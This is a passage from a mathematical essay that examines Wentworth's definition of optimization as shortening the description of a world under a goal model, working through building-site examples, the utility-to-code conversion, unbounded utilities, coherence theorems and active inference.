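Wentworth gave two readings of what it means for the parameters to have a value in M1(θ), each matching a school of decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect on learning that it had happened, M1(θ) is a base model conditioned on θ. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects, M1(θ) is the base model after an intervention that sets θ from outside and disconnects it from whatever normally determines it.

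Whether anything has been optimized can depend on which reading is used. In one example, the base model gives the four states of the site the same probabilities as M2 does, and the builders fly a flag if and only if the house is finished. The parameter θ is the position of the flag.

An observer who learns that the flag is up can be sure that the house is finished, and L is 1 bit. If the flag is down, the house is half-built with probability 1/2 and the lumber is on one side or the other with probability 1/4 each, so L is 2.5 bits. On the conditioning reading, changing the flag from down to up shortens the description by 1.5 bits.

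Raising the flag, however, doesn't build anything. If a passer-by sets the flag's position, the probabilities of the four states don't change, and L is 1.75 bits whether the flag is up or down. On the intervention reading, moving the flag therefore doesn't reduce L. It doesn't violate the definition either, because every value of θ gives the smallest possible L and the condition permits equality there. Any rule for moving the flag would pass, so the test is informative only when the parameters affect X.

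### Many starting values

A single change from a bad θ to a good one could be luck, so Wentworth added that the step from θ to θ′ should work for many different starting values. He described this as roughly what Flint meant by a system that reaches its target despite disturbances. The inequality covers one step, but repeating the process with each θ′ as the next θ gives a sequence of ever shorter descriptions.

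In *The ground of optimization*, a disturbance changes the state of the whole system, while here the starting value is a value of the parameters θ. The two match if we let θ be the arrangement of the building site this evening and X its arrangement tomorrow evening. Moving some timber during the night then changes θ, and the builders pass the test if they still bring the site closer to a finished house.

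This requirement restores the range of starting conditions that Yudkowsky's formula left out, so it distinguishes the builders from the line of dominoes. But the definition gives no number for "many", and a rule that already contains the best plan can satisfy the condition from every start by discarding the old plan and returning the best one.

### The clause about equality

If θ already gives the smallest possible L, the global minimum, the inequality alone guarantees that θ′ does too. The clause about equality also requires the average description to become strictly shorter when starting from any other θ.

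This excludes many processes that people ordinarily call optimization. Suppose a site manager can choose among six work schedules, which lead to these average lengths:

| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L in bits | 3 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Each week the manager compares the current schedule with its neighbours in the table and switches to the best of them if that is an improvement. Starting from schedule 1, she moves to 2 and then to 3. Both neighbours of schedule 3 are worse, so she stays at this local minimum, although schedule 6 would save another 0.75 bits. She fails the condition because L stops changing before it reaches its lowest value.

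She fails it only at schedule 3. From each of the other five, her next step either strictly improves the schedule or stays at the global minimum. Judged one step at a time, her method therefore works from five of the six starting values, but it reaches the global minimum from only three, because schedules 1, 2 and 3 all lead to schedule 3.

Other definitions include such cases. The wiki page *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts to define optimization include any system that settles into an attractor, a state or set of states toward which nearby states move. Under these definitions, a ball that rolls into the nearest hollow is optimizing, even if a deeper hollow lies over the next hill. The page accepts this consequence, although it treats simple attractors as uninteresting.

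Zangwill's convergence theorem for algorithms, which *Properties of the Sample Mean in Graph Spaces and the Majorize-Minimize-Mean Algorithm* (2015) sets out, has a condition much like Wentworth's but less severe. The theorem concerns a process that repeatedly replaces one point with another. It requires a continuous function that strictly decreases at each step from a point outside a "solution set" and does not increase at a step from a point inside it. Whoever applies the theorem chooses the solution set. *Maximum Consensus Parameter Estimation by Reweighted ℓ1 Methods* (2018), for instance, uses all stationary points, where the function has no slope, so its algorithm qualifies even if it ends at a local minimum.

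Adding a solution set to Wentworth's definition would make it cover the manager. With schedules 3 and 6 in the set, her method meets the definition from every starting schedule. But the user would also have to choose the set, and a careless choice would make the definition trivial. If the set contains all six schedules, a manager who never changes anything also meets the definition.

Wentworth's clause also doesn't guarantee that the system reaches the minimum. Suppose the site holds lumber on the left with probability q and a finished house otherwise, so the average description length is L = 1 + 2q bits. A rule moves q halfway toward 1/2 while q is above 1/2, and sets q to 0 otherwise. Starting from q = 1, L falls from 3 bits to 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on. Every step is a strict improvement, and the rule satisfies Wentworth's condition for every q, but from this start L stays above 2 bits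 even though the minimum is 1. Zangwill's theorem excludes this rule by requiring the process to be "closed" outside the solution set, which here rules out the sudden jump at q = 1/2, but Wentworth's definition has no such requirement.

In a later comment, Wentworth gave a looser condition without the clause. It requires some part of the system to choose θ′ so that L is no higher than it would be for some other values of θ, preferably across a range of environments. Schedule 3 now passes, since it does better than schedules 1, 2 and 4. But every schedule except the worst also passes, so the condition must also specify how many alternatives the chosen value has to beat.

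### Entropy plus KL divergence

KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so the average description length splits into two parts:

L(θ) = H(M1) + KL(M1‖M2)

*Elements of Information Theory* has the same formula for whole-number codewords, where rounding up can add anything less than one further bit.

Wentworth's post writes the KL divergence in the wrong order, with M2 first. Lang noticed this in his review, along with two missing minus signs, one of which Wentworth has since restored. If the house is certainly finished, the divergence is 1 bit in the correct order and infinite in the other. If M1 instead makes the four states equally probable, the divergence is 0.25 bits in either order, so that example would not reveal the error.

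### The finished house and the goal model

Wentworth interpreted the two terms as two tasks for an optimizer, making X more predictable and bringing its distribution close to M2. The building site example shows how they combine.

| World distribution M1 | Entropy | KL(M1‖M2) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states equally probable | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| The same as M2 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
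| Certainly finished | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Certainly half-built | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Even chance of finished or lumber on the left | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Certainly lumber on the left | 0 | 3 | 3 |

As with the system that was always in state A, the distribution closest to the model does not have the shortest description. A site that matches M2 exactly still has unused lumber on it a quarter of the time, and takes 0.75 bits more to describe, on average, than one where the house is certain to be finished. Starting from four equally probable states, a builder who guarantees a finished house lowers the entropy by 2 bits but raises the divergence from the goal model by 0.75 bits, so the description becomes 1.25 bits shorter.

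The average length can also fall when the site becomes less predictable. Suppose the lumber is certain to be on the left, and someone then changes the site so that its probabilities exactly match M2's. The entropy rises from 0 to 1.75 bits, but the divergence falls from 3 bits to 0, so the average length falls by 1.25 bits. Optimization in Wentworth's sense therefore doesn't require the state's entropy to fall, unlike the narrowing from many states to few used to measure Flint's idea.

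If the optimizer can give X any distribution, the best choice is to make the state with the shortest codeword certain, because an average cannot be below its smallest member. An anonymous reader concluded that the decomposition was "all about the entropy term" and involved no trade-off like the one between bias and variance in statistics. Wentworth agreed that he had no such trade-off in mind but said that the KL term determines which state to make certain. The table supports him, since the three distributions that each make one site certain have the same entropy and differ only in their KL divergences of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

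The difference between shortening the description and matching M2 also appears with continuous quantities. In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) compared two agents. One maximized the average log-probability of its observations under a "desire distribution", which is the same as minimizing their average description length. The other minimized the KL divergence from that distribution. In their simulation, the desire distribution was a sum of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4, and each agent could adjust the centres and widths of two bell curves of its own. The agent that minimized description length ended with one extremely sharp spike at the peak of the desired curve, while the agent that minimized divergence reproduced the desired curve almost perfectly.

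The two goals converge as the desired distribution becomes more sharply peaked. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) makes the same point by writing the KL divergence as the average description length minus the entropy, and noting that a sharp enough target outweighs the entropy. Suppose we change the goal model for the site to give the finished house a probability of 0.97 and each other state 0.01. Describing the site then takes 0.24 bits on average if its distribution matches the model and 0.04 bits if the house is certain to be finished, so the gap shrinks from 0.75 bits to 0.20.

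### When every option has the same entropy

Wentworth wanted to interpret optimization as making the world look like M2. By the calculation above, this interpretation is right when the optimizer cannot affect the entropy, but wrong in general. He had in mind physical limits on lowering entropy. If H(M1) is the same for every θ, it adds the same number of bits to every option, so the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from M2 has the shortest average description.

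Suppose one state of the site must have probability 1/2, one must have 1/4 and two must have 1/8. The builders can only influence which state gets which probability, so the entropy is always 1.75 bits. If the lumber is on the right with probability 1/2, on the left with probability 1/4, and each remaining state has probability 1/8, the divergence is 0.875 bits and the average length is 2.625 bits. Under this restriction, the builders do best by giving each state the probability it has in M2, which reduces the divergence to 0 and the average length to 1.75 bits.

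### Fixing the entropy by adding variables

Wentworth then claimed that the restriction loses no generality. If the entropy varies, one can add variables to the state to build an equivalent pair of models in which the entropy is constant. His example was a choice between flipping a coin and rolling a die to determine a variable X0. In the enlarged model, both the flip and the roll always happen, and X contains both results as well as X0. The only choice left is which result determines X0. The new goal model, M2′, assigns equal probability to all values of the added variables, whatever X0 is.

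To test this, let X0 be a number from 1 to 6, and let M2 assign probability 1/4 to each of 1 and 2, and 1/8 to each of the other four numbers. The description lengths are then 2 bits for 1 and 2, and 3 bits for the rest. The coin yields 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the die yields each of the six numbers with equal probability.

The coin always gives a number that takes 2 bits, while the die averages (2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 2.67 bits. An optimizer should therefore pick the coin. But the die has far more entropy and is much closer to M2. Its KL divergence from M2 is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for the coin, which never produces 3, 4, 5 or 6.

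The enlarged model has 2 × 6 = 12 equally probable pairs of results. Once the pair is known, X0 adds no uncertainty, so the entropy is log2 12 = 3.585 bits for either choice. Describing the pair with the code for M2′ also takes 3.585 bits, plus the bits for X0.

| | Coin | Die |
|---|---|---|
| **X0 alone** | | |
| Entropy | 1 | 2.585 |
| KL divergence from M2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Average length | 2 | 2.67 |
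| **X0 with both results recorded** | | |
| Entropy | 3.585 | 3.585 |
| KL divergence from M2′ | 2 | 2.67 |
| Average length | 5.585 | 6.25 |

As claimed, the coin still beats the die by 0.67 bits, but the entropy is now fixed and the KL divergence, which previously favoured the die, now favours the coin.

The entropy of X0 still counts, but now as part of the KL divergence. The recorded results carry no information about X0 in M2′, but they determine it completely in the enlarged world, so there the mutual information between X0 and the records equals the whole entropy of X0. The new divergence is the old one plus this mutual information. This gives 1 + 1 = 2 bits for the coin and 0.08 + 2.585 = 2.67 bits for the die, the same as the original average lengths.

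After the construction, "make the world look like M2" is true only if "M2" means M2′ and "the world" includes the records. The optimizer still prefers the coin, even though the die's numbers look more like the original M2. Neither choice can make the enlarged world look much like M2′, because X0 always copies a recorded result and M2′ treats the two as unrelated. Wentworth's equivalence is mathematically sound, but it doesn't support the idea that an optimizer reshapes the original states until their frequencies match the goal model.

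Lang wrote in his review that he didn't fully understand why one could always assume a constant entropy. Another reader of the post, Edouard Harris, had tried to state the claim exactly. He started from models M1(θ) and M2 for a variable X0 whose entropy depends on θ, and added an extra variable X0′ under these conditions:

1. Under the new world distribution M1′(θ), X0 and X0′ are independent, and X0 has the same probabilities as under M1(θ).
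2. Under the new goal model M2′, they are also independent, X0 has the same probabilities as under M2, and all values of X0′ are equally probable.

Harris concluded that the total entropy is then the same for all θ and that the average description length changes only by a constant. Wentworth confirmed the construction and added that one could apply the old M2 to the X0 part and leave the rest alone.

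The claim about description length follows, because describing X0′ always takes the same number of bits under M2′. The claim about entropy needs one more condition. For independent variables, the total entropy is H(X0) + H(X0′), so it stays constant only if the entropy of X0′ rises by exactly as much as the entropy of X0 falls. Adding a separate fair die in both cases satisfies everything on Harris's list, yet the total is 3.585 bits when X0 comes from the coin and 5.17 bits when it comes from the original die.

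In the coin-and-die example, we can fix this by defining X0′ as the result that X0 does not use. When X0 comes from the coin, X0′ is the roll of the die, and vice versa. The total entropy is then 3.585 bits in both cases. If M2′ gives X0′ six equally probable values, the divergences are 1 bit for the coin and 1.67 bits for the die, again a difference of 0.67 bits.

A suitable X0′ exists whenever X0 has a finite number N of values. X0′ can also have N values, with probabilities chosen for each θ so that its entropy is log2 N − H(X0). This is possible because the entropy of a variable with N values can be anything from 0 to log2 N. The two entropies then add up to log2 N for every θ, and KL(M1′‖M2′) equals L(θ), the original average description length. This divergence can reach zero only if the original M2 gives a single state probability 1.

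## 2021 to 2024: turning utility functions into codes and back

The main mathematical result of Wentworth's post is that maximizing expected utility and minimizing average description length are the same task. The proof converts utility functions into codes and codes into utility functions. In the conversion from utilities to codes, one number can be chosen freely.

### From codes to utilities

Suppose someone has already chosen a goal model M2. We can then define the utility of each state as

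u(x) = log2 P(x | M2)

This utility is the negative of the description length, so the expected utility of a plan θ is −L(θ). Each bit a plan cuts from the average description raises expected utility by 1. At the building site, the finished house has utility −1, the half-built house −2 and each pile of lumber −3. No state can have a utility above 0, because no probability exceeds 1. This limit doesn't affect choices, since adding a constant to every utility doesn't change them.

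### From utilities to codes

Now suppose that the owner of the site starts with utilities of 2 for a finished house, 1 for a half-built one and 0 for lumber on either side. These numbers can't be logarithms of probabilities as they stand, because 2^2 + 2^1 + 2^0 + 2^0 is 8 and probabilities must add up to 1. But a utility function may be multiplied by any positive number and shifted by any constant, so we can look for a multiplier α and a shift β such that

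αu(x) + β = log2 P(x | M2)

Raising 2 to the power of each side gives P(x | M2) = 2^β · 2^(αu(x)). Powers of 2 are never negative, so the only remaining requirement is that the probabilities add up to 1. This fixes β at −log2 Z, where Z = Σ 2^(αu(x)), and the goal model is

P(x | M2) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

Wentworth used powers of e instead of 2, which only changes the unit of α. Under this model, a state takes log2 Z − αu(x) bits to describe. Averaging over the world distribution M1(θ) gives

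L(θ) = log2 Z − α E[u]

Since Z is the same for every plan and α is positive, one plan has a shorter average description than another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

For the owner's utilities and α = 1, Z is 8 and the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which is the same goal model as before. The average length is 3 − E[u] bits. The lazy plan has an expected utility of 0 and the better plan has 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so their average lengths are 3 and 1.2 bits, as found earlier.

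Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then at the University of Cambridge, had published the same construction twelve years earlier in *A conversion between utility and information* (2009). They also explained why they used the logarithm instead of some other increasing function. They wanted to assign every event a real-valued "reward", with higher rewards for more probable events, and they wanted rewards to add up, so that the reward of having coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. Probabilities multiply, so the function from probability to reward must turn products into sums. The only increasing functions that do this are positive multiples of the logarithm.

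Their rewards agree with utilities for single states but not for groups of states. With base-2 logarithms, the event "finished or half-built" has probability 3/4 at the building site and a reward of −0.415, higher than the −1 for the finished house alone. By contrast, if all we know is that the house is finished or half-built, the expected utility must lie between the utilities of those two states.

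### The free number α

The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes β but not α. A single utility function therefore corresponds to a whole family of goal models, one for each positive α. For the owner's utilities of 2, 1, 0 and 0, some members of the family are:

| α | Finished house | Half-built house | Lumber, each side | Bits saved by the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.254 | 0.237 | 0.18 |
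| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.968 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 9 |

The four states become equally probable as α approaches 0, and nearly all the probability moves to the finished house as α grows. Ortega and Braun called 1/α the temperature, by analogy with physics, where a hot system spreads over many states and a cold one settles into the state of lowest energy. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes α as the conversion factor between utilities and information.

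Wentworth also described this freedom without mentioning utilities. Raising every probability in M2 to the same positive power and dividing by the new total gives another goal model that leads to the same choices. For example, squaring 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 gives the ratio 16 : 4 : 1 : 1, which is the row for α = 2.

The same α has to apply to every utility in a total. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) extends the equivalence to rewards received at several times, with a separate preference distribution for each time but one common multiplier. Suppose the owner inspects the site after one month and again after two. Plan A has a finished house at the first inspection but only a pile of lumber at the second, because the house has collapsed, for a total utility of 2. Plan B has lumber at the first inspection and a half-built house at the second, for a total of 1. With α = 1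 for both months, the descriptions take 4 bits under plan A and 5 under plan B, so the plan with the higher utility has the shorter description. With α = 1 for the first month and α = 5 for the second, they take 11.05 and 8.05 bits, so plan B has the shorter description despite its lower utility.

### Built-in meanings

Wentworth thought the translation gives utility functions "built-in 'meanings'", making them more than preference orderings. A utility function would then describe the kind of world the optimizer is trying to bring about.

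The free α weakens this claim. The owner's preferences don't determine whether the goal model gives the finished house a probability of 0.27 or 0.97, so there is no single world that the owner wants the site to resemble. The choice of α can even reverse which of two sites resembles the model more, as the KL divergences show:

| State of the site | KL from M2, α = 0.1 | KL from M2, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
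| House certainly finished | 1.88 bits | 0.05 bits |
| All four states equally probable | 0.002 bits | 4.30 bits |

With α = 0.1, a site in a completely random state matches the goal model almost perfectly, while a site with a finished house matches it poorly. In both cases, the owner prefers the finished house and its average description is shorter. The reversal can occur only because the two sites have different entropies.

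The probabilities in M2 therefore mean little on their own. Some features are the same for every α, but they already follow from the utility function. The best state is always the most probable, and the half-built house is always midway between the finished house and the lumber in description length, as it is in utility.

More usefully, the goal model treats separable preferences as independent. Suppose the owner also wants a garden and values it at 1 util (a unit of utility), whether or not the house is finished. Adding utilities multiplies probabilities, so the house and the garden are independent in the goal model for any α. With α = 1, a garden has probability 2/3 with or without a finished house. If the owner instead values a garden only next to a finished house, its probability is still 2/3 with the house but falls to 1/2 without it. Mutual information can then describe how the owner's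 wishes depend on one another, although its size in bits changes with α.

So the translation adds nothing to the preferences, but it lets the theorems of information theory apply to them. If someone specifies M2 directly and cares about its exact probabilities, those probabilities have a meaning. But no one can infer them from an optimizer's choices between plans, because every model in the family leads to the same choices. The lack of a fixed scale became a more serious problem in 2023, when other writers asked whether the bits measure how much optimization has occurred.

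### Utilities with no upper limit

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, objected that many utility functions have no upper limit. If utility is the number of paperclips in existence, for example, there is a better state for every state. Description lengths can't fall below zero, and every goal model has at least one state with the shortest description. A best possible state therefore always exists when minimizing description length, but not when maximizing paperclips.

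Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimized it. The perfectly optimized world can always be described in about one bit, because the descriptions of other worlds get longer instead.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose each paperclip is worth 1 util, α is 1, and there can be at most 10 clips. Then Z = 2^0 + 2^1 + ... + 2^10 = 2,047, and log2 Z is almost exactly 11. Ten clips take about 1 bit to describe, nine take 2, and no clips take 11. Raising the cap has this effect:

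| Cap on clips | No clips | Ten clips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 bits | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| 100 | 101 bits | 91 bits | 10 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,001 bits | 991 bits | 10 bits |

With a cap of N, describing a state with n clips takes about N + 1 − n bits. As N grows, the length for any fixed number of clips grows without limit, but the difference between any two such lengths stays the same. Wentworth proposed keeping only the differences. Dropping the common term N + 1 leaves −n, the number of bits a state with n clips takes relative to a state with none.

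The result is an **improper distribution**, a set of weights whose sum is infinite, so they cannot be rescaled to add up to 1. Statisticians sometimes use such distributions as priors. Wentworth compared the subtraction with the usual treatment of continuous quantities. Writing a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits, so information theorists describe it to some fixed precision. Making the precision ten times finer adds about 3.32 bits to every description, and the extra bits cancel when one compares two values.

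The reply preserves the ranking of the paperclip maximizer's options but not the code, because a relative length of −10 bits can't be the length of a codeword. Sonata Green, the reader who had wanted cubbyholes in a wall, showed the problem for codewords with whole numbers of digits. If zero holes take 11 digits and every extra hole must shorten the codeword by at least one digit, eleven holes leave a codeword with no digits, and twelve would need a shorter one. The goal model is also lost, because the probability of any particular number of clips falls toward zero as the cap rises, so in the limit there is no distribution for the world to resemble.

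What prevents a proper code from existing is that Z is infinite, which isn't the same as the utility being unbounded. Three utility functions over the whole numbers show the difference:

- **Utility n, one util per clip.** The sum 1 + 2 + 4 + ... is infinite, so no proper goal model exists.
- **Utility −n, one util lost per clip.** This function has no lower limit, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. The goal model gives n clips a probability of 2^−(n+1) and a description of n + 1 bits.
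- **The same utility for every n.** This function is bounded in both directions, yet 1 + 1 + 1 + ... is infinite. No distribution makes all whole numbers equally probable.

Wentworth himself used constant utility as an example. It is also a counterexample to a theorem of Ortega and Braun, who claimed that the construction works for every α whenever there are countably many states and the utilities are bounded above. Their proof divides by Z without checking that Z is finite.

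An upper limit isn't enough because of the Kraft inequality. Suppose infinitely many states are at least as good as a state whose codeword has 5 bits. Each of them needs a codeword of at most 5 bits, which covers at least 1/32 of the line, and only 32 such segments fit. A proper code can therefore exist only if, for each state, finitely many states are at least as good. Even then, a proper code may exist only when α is large enough. For example, if the utility of n clips is −log2 n, starting from one clip, the weights are 1/n^α, and their sum is finite only when α is greater than 1.

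When utilities are unbounded, expected utility can also fail to distinguish a better lottery from a worse one, whether or not codes are involved. A lottery with a 1/2 chance of 2 clips, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on has an infinite expected number of clips, because each prize adds 1 to the total. Adding one clip to every prize makes every outcome better, but the expected utility is still infinite. Measuring code lengths relative to zero clips doesn't help, because the average relative length is minus infinity for both lotteries.

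### The comparison with the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation

Another reader, Adele Lopez, thought the equivalence gave an intuitive explanation of the **Jeffrey-Bolker rotation**, a way of exchanging probability for utility without changing any preference. Alex Mennen disagreed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with Lopez that the ideas were related, but thought Wentworth had reached his somewhat independently.

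The rotation comes from a form of decision theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent has preferences between events. Abram Demski explained it geometrically in *Probability is real and value is complex*. Each event E has a probability P(E), an expected utility V(E), and their product Q(E) = P(E)·V(E). If we draw each event as an arrow that goes P units to the right and Q units up, the arrow's slope is the event's expected utility. For two events that can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows.

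Turning all the arrows by the same angle changes their slopes but not their order, as long as they all still point to the right. The turned arrows therefore express the same preferences with different probabilities and utilities. In Demski's example, a traveller can take the left or the right path and doesn't know which of two equally probable worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller also treats her own choice as undecided, so each combination has probability 1/4. Turning the arrows by 30 degrees, and then scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1, gives:

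| Event | P before | V before | P after | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

The left path is better before and after the rotation, but the rotation changes the beliefs behind that choice. Before the rotation, the choice of path gives no information about the world. Afterwards, taking the left path is evidence of being in Right World, which then has a probability of about 0.75.

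Mennen objected that the rotation starts from the agent's beliefs and multiplies them by utility, whereas Wentworth turns utility into a distribution without using beliefs. In the building site example, if the owner thinks the four states are equally probable, Q is proportional to 2, 1, 0 and 0. Scaled to add up to 1, this gives the finished house 0.67 and the half-built house 0.33. If the owner's beliefs change to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, these shares become 0.8 and 0.2. Wentworth's M2 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the utilities and α.

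Changing α also leaves the world distribution M1 unchanged, while the rotation changes the probabilities themselves. Mennen was therefore right about the mathematics. The two constructions are similar only in that both express preferences using something that looks like a probability distribution.

### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth returned to the equivalence in 2024 while defending coherence theorems, which connect consistent preferences with good strategies. Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, gives the general form on its page *Coherence theorems*. If an agent's behaviour doesn't fit any consistent preference ordering, the agent must be following a dominated strategy, one that gives up something the agent wants without gaining anything. Whether anyone has proved such a theorem is disputed. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism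 Forum, argues that none of the results usually cited, including the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth proved a small result that needs no trades or money. An agent moves through a series of states. At each step it sees the current state and takes an action, and the two together determine the next state. Only the final state has a value. The theorem shows that some policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) are not optimal for any assignment of values to the final states, except the trivial one that values them all equally.

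A reader illustrated this with a building that has a front door, a side door and two prize rooms, A and B. Both rooms are reachable from both doors. A visitor's policy is to go to A from the front door and to B from the side door. The first choice is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if B is worth at least as much as A, so the rooms must have equal value. Every policy is then optimal. The general proof works backward from the final states and links such equalities. If the links connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when those states have equal value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some unequal values.

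We can restate the result in terms of description length by turning the rooms' values into a code. The visitor's policy minimizes the final state's description length only if the code gives both rooms codewords of equal length.

The theorem depends on leaving out earlier rewards and information about the past. If rewards can be chosen freely at every step, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards, because one can reward whatever it does. The same happens if the final state records which door the visitor used. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states, and a code can give short codewords to only the two that the visitor reaches. Wentworth concluded that coherence has substantial consequences only for agents whose goals concern things far from their decisions, which here means later in time.

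A reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* objected that the proof assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Coherence theorems usually start from preferences and derive a utility function from them, using arguments about trades and dominated strategies. Wentworth's theorem instead starts with an agent that is trying to maximize values assigned to outcomes.

Wentworth replied that his 2021 result was an important complement to the toy theorem, and that it showed that optimization in Yudkowsky's and Flint's sense amounts to maximizing some utility function over the part of the world being optimized. That result didn't require a separate optimizer, while the toy theorem adds one and describes what a policy must be like to optimize something far away. The reader said they had misunderstood the theorem's purpose and withdrew that objection, but still maintained that any system counts as an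 optimizer under some code.

The 2021 result supports less than Wentworth's reply suggests. It translates a fixed code into a utility function, but someone has to supply the code. Neither Yudkowsky's ranking nor Flint's target set determines one. The result also assumes that an optimizer cares about the average description length, which makes the objective an expected utility.

Suppose a cautious builder minimizes the longest description that could result from his choice. He prefers a house that is certain to be half-built, at 2 bits, to any gamble between a finished house and lumber, even one with a one-in-a-million chance of lumber, because lumber takes 3 bits. No such gamble is exactly as good to him as the half-built house, which violates the continuity condition of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. His preferences therefore have no expected-utility representation, although he uses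 the same code as the other builders and also prefers shorter descriptions.

The toy theorem can't rule out the cautious builder because it doesn't involve chance. When each policy leads to one certain final state, the average description length equals the longest. Wentworth called the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. His proof fails if the agent can't see the whole current state, and he hoped for a stronger theorem that would derive the agent's probabilities together with its values.

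## The same formula in neuroscience and control theory

At the end of his 2021 post, Wentworth guessed that "Karl Friston has already said all this". Friston is a neuroscientist at University College London and the main developer of active inference, a theory in which perception and action both reduce a single quantity. Wentworth was right about the formula, since his average description length is one of two terms in what Friston calls expected free energy. The other term rewards gathering information, and it can change which plan is best. Control theorists, who study how to steer a system toward a goal, use a related formula that penalizes departures from what the system would do if left alone.

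### Surprise and free energy

Active inference describes an agent with a model m of how its sensations arise. The surprise of a sensation s is −log2 P(s | m), which is the description length of s in the code built for m. In their 2012 dialogue *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, Thornton, Friston and Clark stress that this quantity measures improbability, not the feeling of surprise.

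To calculate surprise exactly, an agent would have to add up probabilities over every hidden cause that could have produced the sensation. Friston's agents instead use free energy, which is the surprise plus the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs about the hidden causes from those that Bayes' rule would give. Free energy is therefore never below the surprise. Perception lowers free energy by improving the beliefs, and action lowers it by changing the sensations. The theory resembles Wentworth's in its treatment of action, because the agent keeps the code fixed and changes the world.

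### Expected free energy

To choose a plan, the agent needs a quantity it can calculate before the sensations arrive. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) splits this quantity into two parts. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is

G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) log2 P̃(o) − I(O; X)

Here π is the plan, o is an observation, and Q(o | π) is the probability the agent assigns to that observation under the plan. P̃ is the distribution of preferred outcomes, and X is the hidden state of the world. The paper writes the last term as the average KL divergence of the agent's beliefs about X after the observation from its beliefs before it. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, this average is the mutual information between the observation and X.

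The sum containing P̃ is the "extrinsic value" term. Replacing π with θ, Q with M1 and P̃ with M2 turns it into Wentworth's L(θ). *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) takes the split into two terms from a 2019 paper by Thomas Parr and Friston, which predates Wentworth's post. The link with utility is also older. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) notes that removing the information term leaves expected utility, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) identifies extrinsic value with reward and utility.

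*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) says that equating an outcome's utility with the logarithm of its probability seems odd at first, because people can want things they think unlikely. The paper concludes that the method is Bayesian decision theory in different notation, provided the probabilities are chosen to match the utilities. The conversion between utilities and codes in the previous section is likewise a change of notation.

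Wentworth's X can be any part of the world, while P̃ usually covers only what the agent observes. A builder could shorten the description of his observations without changing the building site, by hanging a photograph of a finished house in front of his window.

### What the information term changes

Suppose the lumber on a building site is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the night watchman does not know which. If he stays in his hut, he sees a dark window. If he walks out with a torch, he sees lumber on one side. His preferred distribution assigns a probability of 0.4 to the dark window and 0.3 to each view of the lumber.

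The dark window takes 1.32 bits to describe and either view of the lumber takes 1.74, so on description length alone he should stay in. But on a clear night, going out also gives him one bit of information about where the lumber is. This reduces the expected free energy of going out to 0.74 bits, so an active inference agent goes out. If fog makes him mistake the side one time in five, the information falls to 0.28 bits, the expected free energy rises to 1.46 bits, and he stays in.

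If nobody moves the lumber, he has nothing left to learn the next night, and he stays in his hut under either rule. Millidge and colleagues expect that, in general, as an agent learns a predictable environment, the information term shrinks toward zero and expected free energy approaches the average description length.

An agent that only maximizes expected utility might also go out if knowing where the lumber is would help it later, but active inference rewards the information even if the agent never uses it. If the preferred distribution makes every observation equally probable, all plans have the same average description length. Wentworth's definition then favours none of them, but an active inference agent still explores. *Active inference* (2019) treats this case as the basic remaining difference between active inference and reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

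The information term also makes the scale of the preferences matter. Cubing the watchman's preferred probabilities and rescaling them corresponds to setting α = 3 in the previous section. The gap in description length between staying in and going out then grows from 0.42 to 1.25 bits. Wentworth's optimizer stays in either way. On a clear night, the active inference agent goes out when the gap is 0.42 bits but stays in when it is 1.25, because going out provides only one bit of information. An observer could therefore learn something about α from this agent's choices, which is impossible when the agent minimizes description length alone.

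### Three ways to treat variety

The entropy of the observations is the sum of two parts, H(O) = H(O | X) + I(O; X). We can use this to write the objectives in a common form:

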